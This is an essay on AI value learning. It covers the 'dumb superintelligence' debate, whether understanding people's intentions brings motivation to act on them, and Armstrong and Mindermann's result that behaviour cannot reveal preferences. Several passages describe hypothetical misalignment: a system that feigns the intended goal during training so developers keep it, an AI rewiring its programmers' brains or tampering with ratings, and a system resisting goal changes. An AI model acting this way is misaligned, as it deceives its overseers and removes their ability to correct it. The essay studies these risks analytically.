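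Taylor and colleagues want a procedure that detects when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flags its predictions accordingly. Szita and Szepesvári's "agnostic" version of KWIK, from 2011, handles some cases in which none of the learner's hypotheses is correct. However, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the hypotheses are linear. If that number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require about a billion labels. As of 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones, and Taylor and colleagues considered it an open question whether they could be extended to neural networks.

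### Searching for the missing concept

Arbital's list of possible approaches includes a test that might show a learner it has missed something. The learner generates random examples of the concept it has learned, and a second program tries to tell them apart from the real positive examples. With the brightness rule, the random examples would mostly be bright fields of pixels with no tank in them. The second program could easily separate these from photographs, which would show that the real examples share something the brightness rule doesn't capture.

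The learner can rule out trees as the feature that distinguishes the tank photographs, because trees also appear in the empty-forest pictures. The feature might be tanks, but it could also be long shadows, a shared date, or the way a particular lab developed the film. Each of these is a candidate concept, and the learner has to decide which to ask about first, which is a smaller version of the problem of wind and brains.

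Training several diverse classifiers, as with the cows on grass, has similar limits. The classifiers need some pictures on which they can differ, and their differences have to include the one that matters. Classifiers that disagreed only about shadows and film grain would be of little help to the army. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022) is an interview about a closely related problem, which is how to extend a concept beyond the situations in which a system learned it when more than one extension may fit.

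The last entry on Arbital's list is "Something something Gricean implication". The philosopher Paul Grice studied how listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming the speaker is cooperative. On this reasoning, someone who wanted a sunshine detector would have had no reason to park tanks in a forest. This is a good argument for "tanks", and probably the one most people would give, but it relies on knowing about people and their purposes, so a learner that is still working out what a user is can't make it.

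### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A learner can also do without a list of candidate concepts and ask whenever a case is unlike anything it has a label for. Amodei and colleagues discussed this kind of caution in 2016 under robustness to distributional change, where one response is to detect that a case is new and then act conservatively, for instance by consulting a human. Taylor and colleagues regard robustness to distributional change as the same underlying technical problem as detecting ambiguity.

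In some simple versions of this, the number of questions has a limit. Suppose a learner measures only brightness, from 0 to 100, and asks about any picture more than 5 points from every labelled picture. The pictures it asks about must all be more than 5 points apart, so it can ask about at most 20. If it uses three such measurements and asks about any picture that differs from each labelled picture by more than 5 points on at least one measurement, the limit is 20³ = 8,000. With six measurements, the limit is 64 million.

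This replaces realizability with the assumption that similar cases have the same label. That assumption fails for the learner that measures only brightness, because a tank under cloud is as dark as an empty forest under cloud and so looks familiar. Measuring shape as well would make the tank stand out, but measuring everything would make nearly every picture unfamiliar, including one taken from a slightly different angle, so someone still has to decide which differences count.

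### Forecasting answers without listing concepts

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a system could represent ambiguity with a joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries, instead of as disagreement between hypotheses. The distribution would give a probability to every combination of answers. Such a system would be uncertain only about the answers, whereas an active learner is uncertain about which hypothesis is correct, and perhaps also about the right answers given that hypothesis.

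For two queries, such a distribution might look like this:

| Answer for a tank under cloud | Answer for an empty forest in sunshine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 50% |
| no | yes | 20% |
| no | no | 30% |
| yes | yes | 0% |

Before the system asks anything, it assigns a 50% probability to the analyst answering "yes" for the tank under cloud. If she answers "yes", the probability of a "yes" for the empty forest falls from 20% to 0%. If she answers "no", it rises to 40%. The first three rows match the concepts "tank", "bright" and "tank and bright", but the system does not need to name them.

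Taylor and colleagues think useful guarantees may be possible if the distribution contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it mixes a good distribution with some others. If the good one starts with a weight of 1%, the mixture gives any sequence of answers, however long, at least a hundredth of the probability that the good one gives it. The mixture therefore can't keep predicting much worse than the good distribution forever. This requirement is weaker than having the correct concept on a list, but designers still have to include a good distribution. They would also need approximations, because a full table for only 20 yes-or-no queries has more than a million rows.

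A table like this contains only predicted answers, so it could give a system some of what Christiano's argument requires before the system has any concept of a person. But the table covers any answer the system receives, whoever gave it. If a colleague uses the analyst's desk and types a label, the system will treat it as another answer from the same source.

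## Does understanding what was meant lead a system to act on it?

Christiano's view allows for a system that correctly predicts what people meant and then does something else. Some critics doubt that a highly intelligent machine would do this. They think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand people too well to act on a grotesque misreading of their wishes. If they are right, a system that infers well enough what people meant will also be motivated to do it, and designers don't have to supply that motivation separately.

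### The dumb superintelligence

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, seems to have coined the phrase "dumb superintelligence" by 2012. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he criticises a family of scenarios about machines with benevolent goals. In one, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In another, which MIRI published, a machine meant to make people happy rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

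Loosemore thinks these scenarios contradict themselves because the machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars.

Some opponents took him to mean that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to do any harm. He rejected that reading in an online discussion. He objected that the imagined machine is absurdly incoherent about happiness but brilliant at everything else. To stop people from pulling its plug, it would have to understand many subtle things about them. He saw no reason to expect it to understand all of that and then fail to understand happiness, whose complications are the subject of much of human literature, and he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who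 did.

He blames the scenarios on the assumption that a machine would store its knowledge as explicit statements and its aims as explicit goals, and would pick the action with the highest expected score. People who imagine such machines also tend to give them what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. But a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut a search short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error, it ought to take them seriously, whereas the scenario only works if it replies "I don't care".

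Loosemore describes an alternative design in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's aims would be spread across the same network as its knowledge, so a single wrong line of code couldn't override everything it knew about happiness. He points out that the world's roughly seven billion people are general intelligences of this second type, and that nobody has built one of the first type.

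His point about fallibility covers mistaken beliefs better than it covers mistaken goals. Imagine a machine that rates outcomes only by how much pleasure they contain, and that gives the drip 100 and a pleasant society 60. It could be wrong about the amount of pleasure, and it would check if it knew it was fallible. But the programmers are telling it that they would rate the drip at 0, not that its estimate of the pleasure is wrong. The machine can believe them and still rate the drip at 100, unless its ratings depend on what the programmers think.

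Loosemore would make a machine's actions depend on what its programmers meant by adding "checking code" that compares its plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire anybody before asking. That is a good reply to the example, since rewiring people is itself an action the machine should have checked.

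It is less clear that anyone could write the check. One participant in the online discussion objected that recognising the inconsistencies that matter to humans takes human judgement. A strict check would shut the machine down whenever it tried something new, while a loose one would let some bad plans through. Another participant suggested that if a machine describes its goal as X and then does something wildly inconsistent with X, it probably never had that goal. Its behaviour would look incoherent to its programmers but would be consistent with its real goal, Z. Loosemore answered that this changed the scenario, which assumes that the machine actually pursues X. His critics replied that the hard part was giving the machine that goal.

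By this stage Loosemore is defending a way to build machines, which is a weaker claim than saying that intelligence makes them safe. He also predicts in the 2014 paper that a machine with a contradiction in its design would notice it and modify itself to become safe. In another version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he expects the machine to make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer". The "probably" is sensible, because a machine could remove a conflict between its plan and its check by dropping either one.

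The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the same phrase in a public debate on AI risk in 2023. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, quotes her opening statement in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023). She was responding to an example in which an AI told to fix climate change decides to eliminate humans because they cause the carbon emissions. Mitchell called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and still lack a common-sense understanding of them, including why they made the request.

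Mitchell is probably right about that, but her point is about capability. Someone who worries about the climate example can agree that the AI would know exactly why people wanted the climate fixed. To rule the example out, Mitchell also needs the premise that the AI would act on what it knew.

### Knowing what the programmers meant

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, denied that premise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He supposes that programmers have somehow given an AI the final goal of making us happy. The AI might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. It might meet its goal even better by copying our minds onto a computer, recording one minute of drugged ecstasy, and repeating that minute forever.

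Bostrom then considers the objection that a superintelligent AI must understand that we didn't mean this. He agrees that it may well understand. But the AI pursues happiness as the code defines it, which may not be what the programmers had in mind. It will therefore care about what they meant only as far as this helps it reach its goal. For example, knowing what would alarm the programmers might help it avoid alarming them.

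Soares made a similar point in 2015 using human evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, though he cautions against thinking of natural selection as a person. Humans can learn this without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent. Soares takes the comparison to show that a system can understand the process that created it without being motivated to change its preferences to match.

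The example of evolution is enough to refute the claim that understanding always brings motivation, but it is much weaker evidence about how often machines would have one without the other. Natural selection had no intentions, so people who study it learn only where their desires came from. It also shaped those desires long before anyone understood evolution, and it could not use that understanding once it appeared. Developers, by contrast, can pause a system that already understands them, look at what it does, and train it further. The comparison therefore fits best when a system's goals form before its understanding does.

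### Goals that come before understanding

Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, replied to Loosemore in a September 2013 essay. In it, a man summons a superintelligence and wishes for his values to be fulfilled, but things go badly. The man considers whether the machine was too stupid to understand him, too weak to help, or malicious, and rules out all three. Bensinger adds a fourth possibility, that the machine understood what the man really meant but didn't care.

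Bensinger objects to the obvious remedy of telling the machine to work out what people mean and do that. Programmers have to put this instruction into the "seed", the first, human-written version of a program that then improves itself, before the seed is intelligent enough to interpret it. They can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist yet.

In symbols, let *G* be the rule by which the seed rates outcomes, and let *M*ₜ be its model of the world at time *t*. It chooses the action *a* that maximises

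E[*G*(outcome) | *a*, *M*ₜ].

As the system learns, its model *M*ₜ improves, so the system gets better at finding outcomes that *G* rates highly. Eventually *M*ₜ includes an accurate account of what the programmers wanted *G* to be, but this doesn't change *G*. Designers could instead write a rule that takes the model as an input, *G*(outcome, *M*ₜ), as in Soares's "do what I mean" architecture. But they would have to specify, before the model exists, which part of it counts as "what we meant".

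Bensinger accepts that a correct program for caring about its programmers' true intentions would solve the problem, and he doesn't claim that such a program is impossible. But he argues that finding it would be the whole job, and he suspects that this might be no easier than writing human preferences down directly. "Meaning" might be ten thousand different problems without a common solution. And a system that interpreted all its instructions correctly might still carry them out in dangerous ways.

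He argues that a powerful AI could arrive before anyone has done this job. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so people have many reasons to build more of it. Partial success can also lead to further progress, since a program slightly better than people at improving programs can go on to improve itself. He thinks partial success with values is less likely to lead to improvement, because a half-good machine that edits its own morality is at least as likely to move towards 40% goodness as towards 60%.

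The central step seems valid if designers have to state the goal before the system understands them and cannot revise it afterwards. Both assumptions were natural in 2013 for someone who expected a small hand-written program to improve itself very quickly. Many years later, a reader commented beneath the essay that developers had begun using a model's own understanding of ethics to change its behaviour. The reader's example was constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then trains on the results.

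### What GPT-4 changed

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so a model can already explain what people usually mean by "happy" before anyone tries to give it a goal. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He was writing about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

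Much of the argument that followed was about *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story Yudkowsky published in 2007. A man in a wheelchair tries to save his mother from a burning building with a device called an Outcome Pump, which makes whatever he specifies more likely. It doesn't understand English, so he sets it to maximise his mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A person asked to rescue her wouldn't consider these plans, but to exclude them all from the wish, the son would have to record his judgement of every possible outcome. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality.

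GPT-4 had no trouble seeing that one shouldn't rescue somebody by blowing up the building. Barnett separated three things that a system might have:

1. Understanding. The system knows what people value, but they may not be able to get at this knowledge, because it could lie to them or stay silent.
2. A usable function. People can describe an outcome to the system and get back an honest verdict, about as good as an ordinary person's, on how good or bad the outcome is.
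3. Motivation. The system itself acts to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted the first and had always expected the third to be hard. But he thought its researchers had also expected the second to be hard, and that GPT-4 nearly provided it. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what users intended rather than what they literally typed. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". An engineer could in principle connect that function to a program that searches for the best outcome.

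He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment as a whole was easy. He chose an ordinary person's judgement as the standard because Yudkowsky's story seemed to use it. The story describes the judgements that "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict something as simple as whether a human would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The complexity of human wishes mattered to him because designers have to get it into an AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting it into the AI's predictions. In May 2024 he added a note making the same point to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and pointed out that the story isn't about an AI. Barnett objected that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was answering. He said that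 he too distinguished prediction from preference, and was asking about the usable function in between.

Both had some support in MIRI's earlier writing. Soares opens his 2015 paper by warning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as intended, which is Yudkowsky's distinction. But he also expected that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be hard, and treated this as part of the value learning problem.

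Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Bensinger replied that the example was about the difficulty of writing down any ranking of outcomes that a powerful system could safely maximise, even for a small task, and never depended on a machine misunderstanding the word "fill". If a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a broom that is 99% sure the cauldron is full can still raise its expected score slightly by pouring in another bucket, and flooding the room doesn't lower that score.

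People also disagreed about what a usable function would make possible. One reply to Barnett noted that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Calling a moral philosopher, or Christiano himself, wouldn't solve it either. Others thought the analogy unfair because a person on the phone is slow, doesn't know the situation, and may be less intelligent than the system asking. A language model inside the system could follow all of the system's reasoning and judge every step.

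This makes a language model a much better adviser than a stranger on the phone, but the system still has to be built to take the advice. The system may also search for outcomes that the model wrongly approves of. Suppose the model misjudges one plan in a million. An office that asks it about ten plans a day would take more than 270 years, on average, to encounter a mistake. A planner that searches a billion plans for the highest rating would include about a thousand misjudged plans in its search, and it would choose a bad plan if the model rated that plan above every good one. Soares was unimpressed for a similar reason. He accepted that sufficiently careful people could indirectly identify something worth optimising for, but he didn't think they could state it directly in a form that was safe to give to a superintelligent optimiser.

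Barnett asked Soares to name something people could do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with an indirect answer like those Yudkowsky and Christiano have proposed since then, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this only tangentially tested the ability in question. It would test whether a model can invent a new idea in moral philosophy, which hardly any humans have done.

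The two sides ended up closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. After Barnett clarified his distinction, Bensinger said he better understood why a usable function differs from mere skill with language, although he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. In another comment from MIRI's side, which Barnett quoted, the writer conceded that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well before it could match humans at science in general. Yudkowsky granted that having language models at the centre of AI was a small reason for optimism, because human-readable sentences might become an essential part of a system's thinking. He considered the rise of deep learning a much larger reason for pessimism, because it produces systems whose workings are so hard to inspect.

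### Whether training corrects a wrong goal

Bensinger argued that a system could learn what people value as easily as it learns chemistry and still not learn to pursue it as easily, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that makes a system misjudge people will probably make it misjudge economies and molecules too, so training that rewards accurate predictions tends to remove the flaw. But a system that cares less about human welfare needn't be any worse at predicting the stars, so the same training may not correct its preferences.

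A critic answered that developers decide which failures training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as ignorance. The corrections also get finer as training goes on. For instance, a model that has learned never to lie will be penalized on an example in which a lie protects someone from murderers, and will learn the exception.

Bensinger responded that the right behaviour in training doesn't prove that the system has the right goal. He gave the example of an AI trained to make as much diamond as possible. Its actual goal might be to calculate digits of pi, and it might make diamond only because it believes this will serve that goal better, perhaps having inferred that its programmers want diamond.

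Suppose two systems label every tank photograph in training just as the analyst wants. One is trying to label them the way she means. The other has some unrelated goal, and labels them correctly because it expects the developers to discard a system that doesn't. Both get full marks, so selecting for high scores doesn't favour the first system. Selecting for better understanding doesn't favour it either, because both systems need to know what the analyst means.

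But the second system must know that it is in training, care about what happens later, and see a connection between the two. A simple classifier does none of this. For more capable systems, the example shows that a perfect training score is consistent with both possibilities. Estimating how probable each one is requires other evidence, such as recorded cases of models that could state the intended task but did something else.

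Some of Barnett's supporters also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. Developers could make language models less inclined to flatter users, for example, which looked like control over something that deserves to be called motivation. One participant who shared MIRI's view was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. He worried about whether powerful models would care robustly, meaning that they would have no competing aims, would generalise correctly, and would not go wrong when they optimised much harder. He was conceding that motivation can be trained in existing systems, which moves the disagreement to systems more powerful than any trained so far.

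### Whether a wrong goal is a misunderstanding

A later online dispute showed how easily the word "understand" can obscure the point at issue. An essayist argued against Bostrom that AIs will probably understand the goals we give them before they become superintelligent. As evidence that Bostrom disagreed, he quoted the passage in which the AI may indeed understand that the bliss loop is not what we meant. A reader objected that Bostrom plainly grants there that the AI understands, and that a difference between what we meant and what we coded is a failure of motivation.

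The essayist was thinking about the moment when Bostrom's programmers specify happiness, before any machine exists that knows what they mean by it. Bostrom had stressed that programming languages have no basic term for happiness, so programmers have to define it using mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Training then builds the faulty definition into the system as its goal. The essayist called this a failure of understanding by the whole process that turns people's words into a machine's goals, even if part of the finished machine later understands those words perfectly.

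Critics found this use of "misunderstand" misleading. One of them said that when a programmer makes a syntax error, nobody would seriously say the computer has misunderstood him. At the start of training, the system is a network with random weights, which has no mind that could misunderstand anything. It may be true at that moment that no AI yet understands the goal, but it isn't true that an AI misunderstands it.

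The critics seem to be right about the word, but the essayist's claim doesn't depend on it. He restated it to say, roughly, that designers can now get a detailed representation of a concept like happiness before they train a system to pursue anything. Another participant added that, in practice, developers first train the model's knowledge of the world and only much later add its behaviour as a thin layer on top. Bensinger had assumed the opposite order.

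In this debate's terms, the essayist describes a failure of capability in the training process when it sets the goal, and Bostrom describes a failure of motivation in the finished machine. These can be two stages of the same accident. Christiano asks about the second stage, because his reasoner can already predict what people would say.

The essayist also conceded that he didn't think alignment would happen by default, and he was sure that simple training against a language model's verdicts would go wrong. He thought the problem had gone from one that nobody could solve even in principle to one that was "merely tricky". A sceptic replied that even this was too hopeful. People can see which parts of a network become active along with some behaviour, but the sceptic thought this was far from extracting the exact concept of human values and training another system to pursue it.

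### Pointing a goal at a learned concept

Herd's 2023 essay discusses how designers might use such a concept. He rejects Mitchell's conclusion, since an AI can understand what you mean without wanting to do it. But he thinks her intuition contains something alignment researchers had overlooked. They had assumed an AI might improve suddenly and unpredictably, so it would be madness to let it learn anything before giving it the right goals. Deep networks turned out to learn at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level. Developers can therefore stop partway through training, when the system understands much about people but is not yet dangerous, and attach its goals to concepts it has already learned.

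Herd discusses three ways to do this. The table sets them beside the seed in Bensinger's essay.

| Design | When the system learns what people mean | How designers indicate the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written seed | after it has its goal | lines of code |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | before | people's judgements of sample answers |
| Agent built on a language model | before | instructions in ordinary language |
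| Brain-like system with a separate "critic" | partway through training | the units active when it represents a concept |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train chatbots. People judge a limited number of the model's answers, and the model generalises remarkably well from these judgements. Herd thinks this is because the model already has well-formed concepts for the judgements to pick out. He doesn't consider the method promising enough by itself.

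He has more hope for the second method, in which a language-model agent follows top-level goals written as sentences. The agent would interpret these goals using everything it knows about the words, but designers would still have to choose the words wisely.

The third is a plan by the researcher Steven Byrnes for a system with a "critic", a component that determines how much the system values each thing it considers. Designers would pause training and get the system to think about, for example, human flourishing. They would note which internal units became active, then set the critic to value that pattern highly. The system would then favour plans it associates with human flourishing.

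None of these methods requires anybody to define human flourishing, so they weaken the central step in Bensinger's argument. Developers can't use the finished system's understanding to set its first goals, but they can use what it understands partway through training to help set its later ones. The methods work only if developers can stop training in time and the system doesn't resist the change.

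They also depend on picking out the right concept. One reply to Barnett put this in terms of how complex a goal is, given what the system already knows. To use invented figures, describing what people value from scratch might take a million binary digits, while pointing to it within a good model of the world might take only 50. That reduction supports Barnett. But the same model also contains "what people rate highly", which might take only 40 digits to point to. If both goals fit the training data, and each extra digit halves a goal's starting probability, the wrong one begins with an advantage of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. Understanding shortens the description of both goals, so the outcome depends on the difference in length between them and on whether training includes cases that tell them apart.

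This brings back inductive ambiguity, but between different concepts. A system that knows about armies would hardly confuse tanks with sunshine, so the brightness rule is no longer a candidate. The candidates are now concepts such as "what the analyst means" and "what the analyst would approve of", which agree whenever she isn't mistaken or deceived. The system may be able to explain the difference between them perfectly and still have a goal that refers to the wrong one.

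Herd acknowledges that the methods he favours would give only a loose initial alignment, on cases like those in training. He leaves open whether it would last as the system kept learning, modified itself, or met new situations. Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty in his exchange with Barnett. He would want a powerful AI to have aims such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world, and he thought language models wouldn't learn these from human writing because humans don't hold them as values. A reader answered that people do write about them, and that "keep doing what these people say" is not an exotic idea. A model can certainly learn a concept that people write about but don't live by, though its training data will contain fewer examples of people applying it.

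How much an error of this kind matters depends on what people ask the system to do. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that strange motivations, or even slightly flawed human ones, would be a problem in some systems. But it proposes building systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error. Such a system would mainly need to be motivated to reject options for rogue behaviour, and wouldn't need an exact long-term goal. For example, a labelling system might have a slightly wrong idea of which decoys the analyst wants to see, and so mislabel some. But it would not interfere with her keyboard to get better ratings, provided that its refusal carried over to situations unlike its training.

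## The view that inference alone cannot settle what was meant

The researchers discussed so far all assume that a good enough reasoner could find out what people want. They disagree about when it would find out and whether it would act on the answer. Other researchers doubt that the evidence supports only one answer. They think a system could predict everything a person will say and do, and be entirely willing to do what she wants, yet still be unable to tell what she wants.

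The formal version of this view comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. In a 2020 interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, Filan said that to figure out what people are trying to do, a system has to figure out how they are trying to do it. Most methods assume that people pick the best option, perhaps with some random error. But many human errors are systematic. For example, Shah says that people discount the future more heavily than is plausibly rational. A system that treats all errors as random will mistake a systematic error for a preference.

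### One choice, four explanations

Suppose Anna can have cake or fruit after lunch, and she takes the cake every day. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide any explanation of such behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much Anna wants it. A planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her rationality, habits and biases. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation, and an explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

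At least four explanations fit Anna's lunches:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the option with the highest reward | serve cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the option with the lowest reward | serve fruit |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | takes cake whatever the rewards are | it makes no difference |
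| Weak will | 0 | 1 | wants the best option but gives in to temptation | keep the cake out of sight |

The anti-rational explanation negates both the planner and the reward in the rational one. If the planner −*p* treats every reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The two negations cancel, so both explanations predict that Anna takes the cake.

Watching Anna for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows her policy π perfectly and can therefore predict whatever she does. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the rewards and always outputs π meets this condition. Anna's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything at all.

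Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward leaves Anna's choices unchanged, but this is harmless because her order of preference also stays the same. If she were perfectly rational, the system could resolve other ambiguities by observing her in enough different environments. Neither point helps when the system doesn't know how rational she is.

A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. If fruit is worth 1 to Anna and cake is worth −1, a helper that always serves cake loses 2 points a day. Tossing a coin would limit the expected daily loss to 1 point in the worst case, and no other rule does better without information about her rewards. The general version, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, is that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

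This result holds even with the perfect predictions that Christiano's argument relies on. It is consistent with his forecast that an analyst would call a tank under cloud a "tank". The problem arises when a system goes beyond predicting her answers and tries to infer the goals behind them, so that it can pursue those goals better than she does.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Learners usually get around results like this by preferring simple explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

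Suppose, using invented figures, that the shortest program for everything Anna would ever do is a million binary digits long. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the rewards turns any explanation that fits into a program for her behaviour. If that instruction takes 50 digits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,950 digits. The habit explanation consists of the program for her behaviour plus a wrapper that ignores the rewards. With a 50-digit wrapper, it is 1,000,050 digits long, at most 100 more than the shortest possible explanation. A crude version of the rational explanation, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever Anna does and 0 to everything else, is about as short. The anti-rational version is equally short, since "take the lowest" is no longer than "take the highest".

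The explanation most people would accept probably takes more digits, because it has to separate Anna's wants from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation must specify how large the effect was for a particular person and product to show what the chocolate was really worth to that buyer. If such details make the sensible explanation 1,000 digits longer than the habit explanation, and each digit halves an explanation's starting probability, the odds against the sensible explanation stay at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 however long anyone watches Anna.

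Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the crude explanations are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is not. One critic has suggested that Occam's razor may be enough. This could be true if human behaviour comes from something like goals and a planner, because the shortest program for Anna's behaviour might then already contain the sensible explanation. But that explanation would still have a mirror image of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, so a helper relying on simplicity alone could not decide whether to serve cake or hide it.

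The critic's discussion also included a comparison with physics. People can divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in many odd ways, so a similar argument may show that Occam's razor fails there too. But physicists mostly use their theories to make predictions, and all these divisions predict the same history. A system that acts on Anna's rewards, however, will behave very differently depending on which division it chooses.

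Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Readers have suggested counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the habit explanation runs about as fast as any program for Anna's behaviour. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude the crude explanations in the table, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one in which Anna acts purely from habit on weekdays and perfectly rationally at weekends. In a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he thinks it suggests that the simplicity preferences used in practical machine learning would also be insufficient.

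A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes favouring planners that would do well on average if given random goals, since such planners are more likely to exist. This sensible idea would count heavily against the anti-rational Anna, but the planner that does best on random goals is the perfectly rational one. A system that followed the proposal could therefore conclude that Anna simply wants cake, and treat every other bias as a preference too.

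### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot derive these assumptions from observation alone. For example, its designers might tell it to treat a choice as a mistake if the person regularly regrets it and tries to avoid repeating it.

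Suppose Anna complains every evening that she should have had fruit, and asks the canteen to stop offering her cake. If the system assumes that her complaints are evidence of what she wants, it can conclude that she wants fruit and has a weak will. Without that assumption, her complaints are only more behaviour, and the habit explanation can account for them by adding "complains in the evening" to her list of habits.

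Designers may add such assumptions without noticing. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* warns that programmers who correct a "bug" in a system of this kind often add their own preferences. If the system brings Anna cake and they treat that as a malfunction, they have decided for her that health matters more than pleasure.

It is less clear how many assumptions a system would need. In a discussion with Armstrong, a reader described picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. He thought this example alone ruled out the anti-rational explanation, and that a few more obvious tests might leave mostly harmless explanations. Armstrong agreed that a few constraints rule out many reward functions, including the crude ones. But many remain that are simpler than the right one, and he thought that adding enough constraints to exclude them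 all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The reader wasn't persuaded, and Armstrong wanted to see the constraints written out before he trusted them.

The theorem is compatible with both. It shows that a system needs some assumption in addition to the behaviour and a preference for simplicity, but it doesn't show whether the designers need one page of assumptions or a million pages. Reasoning about the physical world also depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Nobody can derive that from observation, yet people build it into learning systems without much worry.

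### Looking inside the person

A system might get further by examining how a person reaches her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds two kings. With the cards on the table, they give her a full house, which beats anything her opponent Bob could have except four tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think his confidence shows that he has them. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are opposites in this hand.

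Alice's reasoning would show whether she is after money or Bob. She seems to be after money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, and after Bob if she estimates it from his manner and calls when it is below 50%. But this works only if the researcher knows which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob, and winning, and assigning those meanings requires further assumptions.

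Even someone who knows exactly how an agent works may find more than one reasonable interpretation of what it wants. Armstrong imagines an agent whose complete program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until the switch is pressed again. The outsider might be forcing the agent to act against its wishes, freeing it from a constraint, or changing what it enjoys. A reader objected that for a real human, biology would help decide, since an intervention that damaged the person would look more like coercion. That seems right, but it adds the assumption that people's values have something to do with their biological health.

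### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, although he expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour relatively well. He imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes every difficulty of learning and computation, but he considers it far from solved.

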